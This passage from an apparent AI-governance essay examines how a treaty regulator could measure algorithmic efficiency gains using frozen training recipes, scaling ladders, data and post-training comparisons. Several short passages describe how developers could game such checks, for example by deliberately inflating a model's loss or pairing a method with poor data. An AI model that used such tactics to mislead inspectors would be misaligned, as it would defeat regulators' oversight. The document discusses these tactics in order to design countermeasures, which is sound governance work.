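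With separate terms for model size, data, learning rate and batch size, the curves match the measured losses of all runs in the two ladders to within 0.25% and 0.27% on average. An older formula, in which model size and data contribute separately, had about four to six times the error at the best settings. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out the irreducible loss, as some earlier studies did, leads to exponents that are far too low. Because the choice of formula matters, a treaty annex would have to specify it along with the recipe.

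Wang and colleagues require a design that does well on the ladder to also do well in a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens, which takes about 10^21 FLOP. Accepted designs can then become new baselines. This suits a research community, but in a treaty it would amount to re-baselining.

### At which level to read the gain

The rule must specify where to compare the two curves. If it sets a fixed amount of compute, an unchanged recipe keeps the same gain over the LSTM however large the latest models are, which resolves the puzzle of the 63%.

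A gain reported at a given compute level also has to specify which method used that much compute. By the published fits, a transformer can match an LSTM trained with 10^17 FLOP using about 14 times less compute, but an LSTM needs about 37 times more compute to match a transformer trained with 10^17 FLOP. Both figures correctly describe the gain "at 10^17 FLOP". The difference would be small for methods with nearly parallel curves, but a one-line definition would prevent disputes over which figure to use.

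Gains matter most for safety at 10^24 FLOP, where the draft agreement's ban begins, because that is where a better method produces the most capable legal model. Gains at this scale are also the hardest to measure. A regulator could take much of the baseline curve from Marin's Delphi models, which extend to 10^23 FLOP. The new method would have no comparable set of runs, so inspectors would have to extrapolate its curve from smaller ones.

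Projecting a gain to a larger scale magnifies small measurement errors. Suppose inspectors measure a gain at 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, each with an independent error of 5%, and extend the line to 10^24. The error at 10^24 would be about 18%, even if the trend were a straight line. That is tolerable for a limit of 1.5× but not for one of 1.1×. The Chinchilla example also shows that a straight-line projection can be badly wrong.

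Using projections to justify more testing would therefore be safer than using them to justify a ban. Inspectors could apply the 1.5× limit to the highest gain they had measured. If the gain was rising with scale, or the method changed the scaling rule, they would have to add larger runs before approving it.

### What a regulator would have to run

Scher and colleagues' draft provides a convenient unit of compute, 10^22 FLOP, which takes 16 H100s about a week. The five budgets on the ArchSpace ladder add up to 1.44×10^20 FLOP, so one pass takes the same hardware a few hours. For tests that vary model size, the table assumes five sizes.

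| Test of one recipe | Total FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One model at each of the five budgets | 1.4×10^20 | 2.4 hours |
| Five model sizes at each budget | 7.2×10^20 | 12 hours |
| Five sizes and 16 combinations of settings | 1.2×10^22 | 8 days |
| One further run at 10^21 FLOP | 10^21 | 17 hours |
| One further run at 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 | 1 week |
| One run at 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 | 2 years |

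These times assume top speed, and real training would take two to three times as long. The regulator would need to build the baseline's curve only once for each official recipe, but repeat the work for every new method.

*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) used 255 models, 85 for each of three data sets, to build scaling ladders over the same range, from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP.

The most thorough ladder test would occupy the cluster for two to three weeks at realistic speeds. Training five model sizes at both 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP would add 5.5×10^22 FLOP, which would take five and a half weeks at top speed and up to four months in practice. A regulator with several larger clusters could do this for a few important disputes each year. Most cases would have to stop at the 12-hour test, and a developer seeking approval for a method whose gain rises with scale might reasonably be required to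 pay for further testing.

The rule should also state whether tuning counts toward the budget. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide to comparing architectures in particle physics, counts it. If a team spends a fraction f of its budget C on tuning, only (1 − f)·C remains for the final model, so a method that is hard to tune loses some of its advantage. That is fair to a physicist with a fixed budget, but a research regulator should leave tuning out, because the search has to happen only once and everyone who later learns the settings gets the full gain.

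## Whether data and post-training belong in the frozen recipe

ArchSpace trains each new design and its baseline on the same text, and compares them when pretraining ends. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A regulator who copied this setup would miss two large sources of progress: better training data, and everything developers do to a model after pretraining.

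Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of data from that of the rest of the recipe. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public data set and one public "model recipe", meaning everything except the data. The model recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The data sets start with OpenWebText, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, and end with UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more heavily filtered. They trained models on combinations of the two with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

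At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0× gain, and six years of better model recipes gave 3.7×. Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations of data and model recipe at about 3×10^18 FLOP. The sum of one number for the data and one for the model recipe explained 88% of the variance in scores, so most improvements didn't seem to depend on a particular pairing of the two. The remaining 12% includes noise, because they trained each combination only once.

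Even when scores add up, savings in compute may not multiply. Multiplying the two separate gains gives 44×, but Patel and Han estimate that changing both together gives 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 combination, the order of the changes matters a great deal when judged against the illustrative limit of 1.5×.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain | Result under a 1.5× limit |
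|---|---|---|
| New model recipe, old data | 3.7× | Restricted |
| New model recipe, after the data are already new | 1.2× | Allowed |
| New data, old model recipe | 12.0× | Restricted |
| New data, after the model recipe is already new | 4× | Restricted |

The 1.2× figure is uncertain because Patel and Han's error bars for the combined gain run from 0.9× to 1.7×, and part of the drop may come from comparing smaller runs. Still, a regulator could reach opposite conclusions about the same architecture research depending on whether it tested with old or new data.

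### When a newer recipe is a weaker baseline

In two of the results, a newer option scored lower than an older one. GPT-NeoX's model recipe did better than GPT-2's at the smaller budgets but scored lower at 10^19 FLOP. Models trained on the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, scored well below those trained on the older OpenWebText.

Patel and Han think noise in the tests may explain the first result, since GPT-NeoX had a lower loss than GPT-2 on held-out educational web text. The Pile probably did worse because its patents, legal opinions and parliamentary proceedings do little to prepare a model for the tests' multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Patel and Han expect the Pile to do better than OpenWebText in larger runs because OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens. A regulator who had switched to GPT-NeoX and the Pile because they were newer could have weakened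 the baseline without noticing.

The 12× and 3.7× figures may not hold for large models either. Small models have little capacity, so careful filtering helps them more. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times. By contrast, many improvements to model recipes mainly keep very large runs from failing, a benefit that can't appear in a run of 10^19 FLOP.

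Patel and Han focused their tuning on the peak learning rate and didn't search the other settings thoroughly, so they think the uncertainty about model recipes is larger than their error bars. Programming tests might also have favored different data. But inspectors would run most of their comparisons at similar budgets, between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, where the choice of data could easily affect results more than the method under dispute.

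### Frozen or free data

If the data is frozen, the new method and the baseline learn from the same text, so any difference in results comes from the method. But a developer could then improve its data by 12× without changing the official measurement. The MIRI draft counts data curation among the methods used to create frontier models, so a rule with frozen data would need a separate test for data curation.

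The frozen data set also has to be big enough for the largest run. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply. A run of 10^24 FLOP uses about 1.8 trillion, which would mean repeating OpenWebText about 200 times.

If developers may choose their own data, the measurement covers the whole recipe, so a harmless new optimizer could exceed the limit because its inventor used better text than the baseline's. A developer who wanted a low result could pair a strong optimizer with poor text.

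The regulator could avoid both problems by running three new tests: the new method on the frozen data, the frozen model recipe on the new data, and the new method on the new data. With five model sizes at each of ArchSpace's five budgets, the three tests would take about 36 hours on 16 H100s at top speed. Most disputes would need only the first test, because most new architectures and optimizers don't come with their own data.

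### Why loss can't rank data sets

For the tests with new data, inspectors can't compare each model's loss on text from its own data set, because a lower loss may only mean that the text was easier to predict. A model trained on thousands of copies of one legal notice would soon predict that notice almost perfectly and be useless for anything else. In the scaling formulas, the irreducible loss also differs between data sets. Patel and Han used test scores for this reason.

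A common held-out text is better, but any text favors some training data over others. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all measured on the same held-out part of OpenAI's codebase. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train on more code, so they would do better on this text even if they hadn't improved as much elsewhere.

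In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models on three mixtures of text: web pages, code and miscellaneous material. He adjusted for differences between tokenizers and used only text written after the models' training data ended. The three mixtures gave similar results, which is somewhat reassuring, although results on individual data sets sometimes differed more. A regulator could use the same method and average over many kinds of text.

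Developers could also raise the loss on purpose. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any text containing Z, but it could still be very capable. Under a research limit, a subtler version of this trick would make a new method look worse than it is, so inspectors should check test scores alongside the loss.

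### Synthetic and distilled data

Synthetic data are text that an AI model has written for training. In distillation, a smaller model, the student, learns from the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. This counts as a gain of more than 30× only if we leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

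Published estimates usually leave out the teacher's compute. Suppose a developer trains a 10-billion-parameter student on 200 billion synthetic tokens, and the frozen recipe would need 3.6×10^22 FLOP to match it. A teacher the size of DeepSeek-V3 generated the tokens, using about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token.

| What the regulator counts | Total FLOP | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2×10^22 | 3× |
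| Also writing the text | 2.7×10^22 | 1.3× |
| Also training the teacher | 3×10^24 | 0.01× |

The student is over the 1.5× limit by the first count and under it by the second. Counting the teacher's training makes sense for a developer who has to build the teacher first. During a halt, though, suitable teachers would already have been trained, some with far more than the 10^24 FLOP that the draft allows. Anyone with access to them could make a small legal training run much more effective. So a regulator should probably exclude existing teachers' training, count the compute used to write the text, and report the student's own training separately.

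Distillation has a limit that other data improvements lack. Ho notes in the same essay that it helps a student model approach what an existing larger model can do, but doesn't by itself make a higher level of ability possible. An agreement could therefore treat distillation mainly as a problem of access to old models, for example by restricting which models may generate training text, as Scher suggests.

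Better data can produce large gains without a teacher model, however. Patel and Han didn't study synthetic data, and most of their data sets are different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to a blog post on the sources of algorithmic progress, reports a gain of more than 10× on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, without distillation or synthetic data.

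The same reply lists the technique of having a language model reword existing texts about facts and mathematics, which works better than repeating the originals. This would be awkward for a frozen data set because a developer could reword the official data and argue that the content was unchanged. The specification should therefore fix the exact tokens, not just the source documents.

### How a frozen data set ages

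A frozen data set can be hard to keep available, because publishers can withdraw permission for text and websites disappear. Ivanov's project is a small-scale example. He released his code but not the web text, for copyright reasons. Other researchers can collect the text again, but he warns that they may not get identical data.

An official baseline would need legal permission to use its training data long term, and sealed copies of that data in more than one country. If a court ordered the removal of some documents, the regulator could delete them, rerun the baseline at a few compute budgets and publish the result as a new version. Removing a small random share of the data would hardly affect the loss, but removing all the computer code would change the baseline substantially and require a full new set of runs.

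Leaked test questions cause a different error. Once a test is public, its questions and answers spread across the web and into newer data sets. A data set frozen before the test came out can't contain them, so newer data would look better than it is. A commenter on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's estimate of 60× a year listed this contamination as a possible source of bias, though probably not a large one.

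The regulator could write new questions for each test and keep them secret. If it had saved the trained baseline models, it could score them on the new questions without retraining anything. The questions would have to avoid recent events, because a model trained on 2027 text can't answer questions about what happened in 2030. Held-out text would have to avoid them too, because news from 2030 would contain new names and give every newer data set an advantage.

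### What a pretraining baseline misses

Post-training usually combines reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Neither affects a baseline measured by its loss at the end of pretraining.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use pretraining loss to compare their models and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. Limits on loss would apply to each model directly, so they would require an agreed text to measure it on but no baseline recipe.

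Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. His main examples use a combined capability score, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
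| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Kaplan also worries that developers would respond to such a limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry a higher risk of unintended behavior. A research limit that measured only pretraining would create the same incentive.

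How much a pretraining measure misses depends on the period, so a regulator can't assume that either pretraining or post-training will stay unimportant. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress then therefore came from post-training, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. But Cotra and colleagues find that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

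Ivanov estimated the share of capability gains in open-weight models that base-model loss doesn't capture. He fitted an equation to 19 reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 that predicts a model's capability score from its base model's loss and its release date. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval: 35% to 75%) of the 13.3-point annual trend for the best open models. He doubts that this figure would apply directly to closed models or to a world with a cap on loss, where developers would have more reason to improve post-training.

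### The gain from reasoning training

The best-known attempt to express a post-training advance as a compute-equivalent gain is Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published by Anson Ho and Arden Berg in August 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the test scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the first reasoning model, and divided that by the amount GPT-4o had used.

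On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about 9×. Across several tests and models, including two versions of Anthropic's Claude, the estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to total training compute, so counting it would still leave the central estimate above 8×.

This is far above a 1.5× limit, but it isn't a controlled measurement, because Ho and Berg had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. The gain also depends on the task. About a tenth of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no improvement, and OpenAI reportedly found little benefit for personal writing.

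Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question. Ho and Berg thought that about half of the gain came from training and half from longer answers. Ord (2025), in *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, reanalyzed their data for the two Claude models. As Ho and Berg had noted, the newer model wrote about twice as much as the older one even with extended reasoning turned off, so Ord compared the two at equal length.

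| Test | Total improvement | From training, at equal length | From longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 34 points | 6 points | 28 points (82%) |
| GPQA Diamond | 24 points | 9 points | 15 points (63%) |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 49 points | 4 points | 45 points (92%) |

An even split of a 10× gain would give training about 3.2×, since 3.2 × 3.2 is roughly 10. With Ord's shares, training's gain would be between 1.2× and 2.4× depending on the test, so the same training method would fall below a 1.5× limit on some tests and above it on others. This conversion is rough because it assumes a 10× gain on every test and scores that rise steadily with each doubling of compute.

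Ord's comparison is the right one for finding out whether training made a model better at a fixed cost per answer, but it would be too lenient as the only test in a treaty. By his account, the training also taught the model to make good use of answers up to 30 times as long, and a developer with this method could pay for the longer answers. The extra cost may not last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues, in reply to Ord, that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast. Inspectors should therefore measure the gain twice, once at equal length and once with a generous length limit.

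No one seems to have published a newer estimate of this kind for later reasoning models. Ho still used the 10× figure in his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, where he explained that there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend. The main yearly estimate he knew of was Anthropic's informal 3×, which came without any reasoning.

### A public reference for reinforcement learning

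A regulator who wanted to freeze a post-training recipe in 2026 would find usable parts but no accepted standard. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* calls DeepSeek-R1 the main exception to developers' secrecy about reasoning training. R1's reinforcement learning took an estimated 6×10^23 FLOP, about 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. Repeating that training on 16 H100s would take more than a year even at the chips' peak speed, and DeepSeek disclosed little about the data.

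The ScaleRL recipe from Khatri and colleagues is a better starting point for small tests because it combines known methods and comes with fitted curves. Ai2's fully open Olmo 3 could be the initial model. Together they would probably give inspectors a reasonable reference for mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Essays, advice and long research projects are much harder to score automatically.

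The starting model has to be part of the specification. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) pretrained models of ten sizes with 6.5×10^16 to 6.5×10^19 FLOP and then fine-tuned them on puzzles. At each model size, more pretraining consistently led to better results after fine-tuning. A developer's reinforcement learning method could therefore look good because it started from a stronger model.

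Many developers now add mid-training, which is further training on carefully chosen data between pre-training and reinforcement learning. In controlled experiments with artificial reasoning problems, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that splitting a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard, unfamiliar problems. If the baseline left out mid-training, a developer who added it would appear to have a better reinforcement learning method.

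The choice of score can also change the result. In the puzzle experiments, fine-tuning on bare answers raised the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt, and this held at every scale. But as models got larger, it gave a smaller improvement in the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts. Fine-tuning on worked reasoning did better by that measure, especially on harder puzzles. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to learn from, so a regulator who looked only at first attempts could underestimate how well a fine-tuning method prepares a model for it.

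Two developers who start from the same model may use very different practice tasks. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic scoring, according to 凤凰网's report on Kaplan's article. If the official recipe fixed the tasks, it would allow a clean comparison of learning methods but miss gains from better tasks. To measure those gains, a developer's new tasks would need a separate comparison against the official ones, with the same learning method and starting model, and a final test on problems that appear in neither set.
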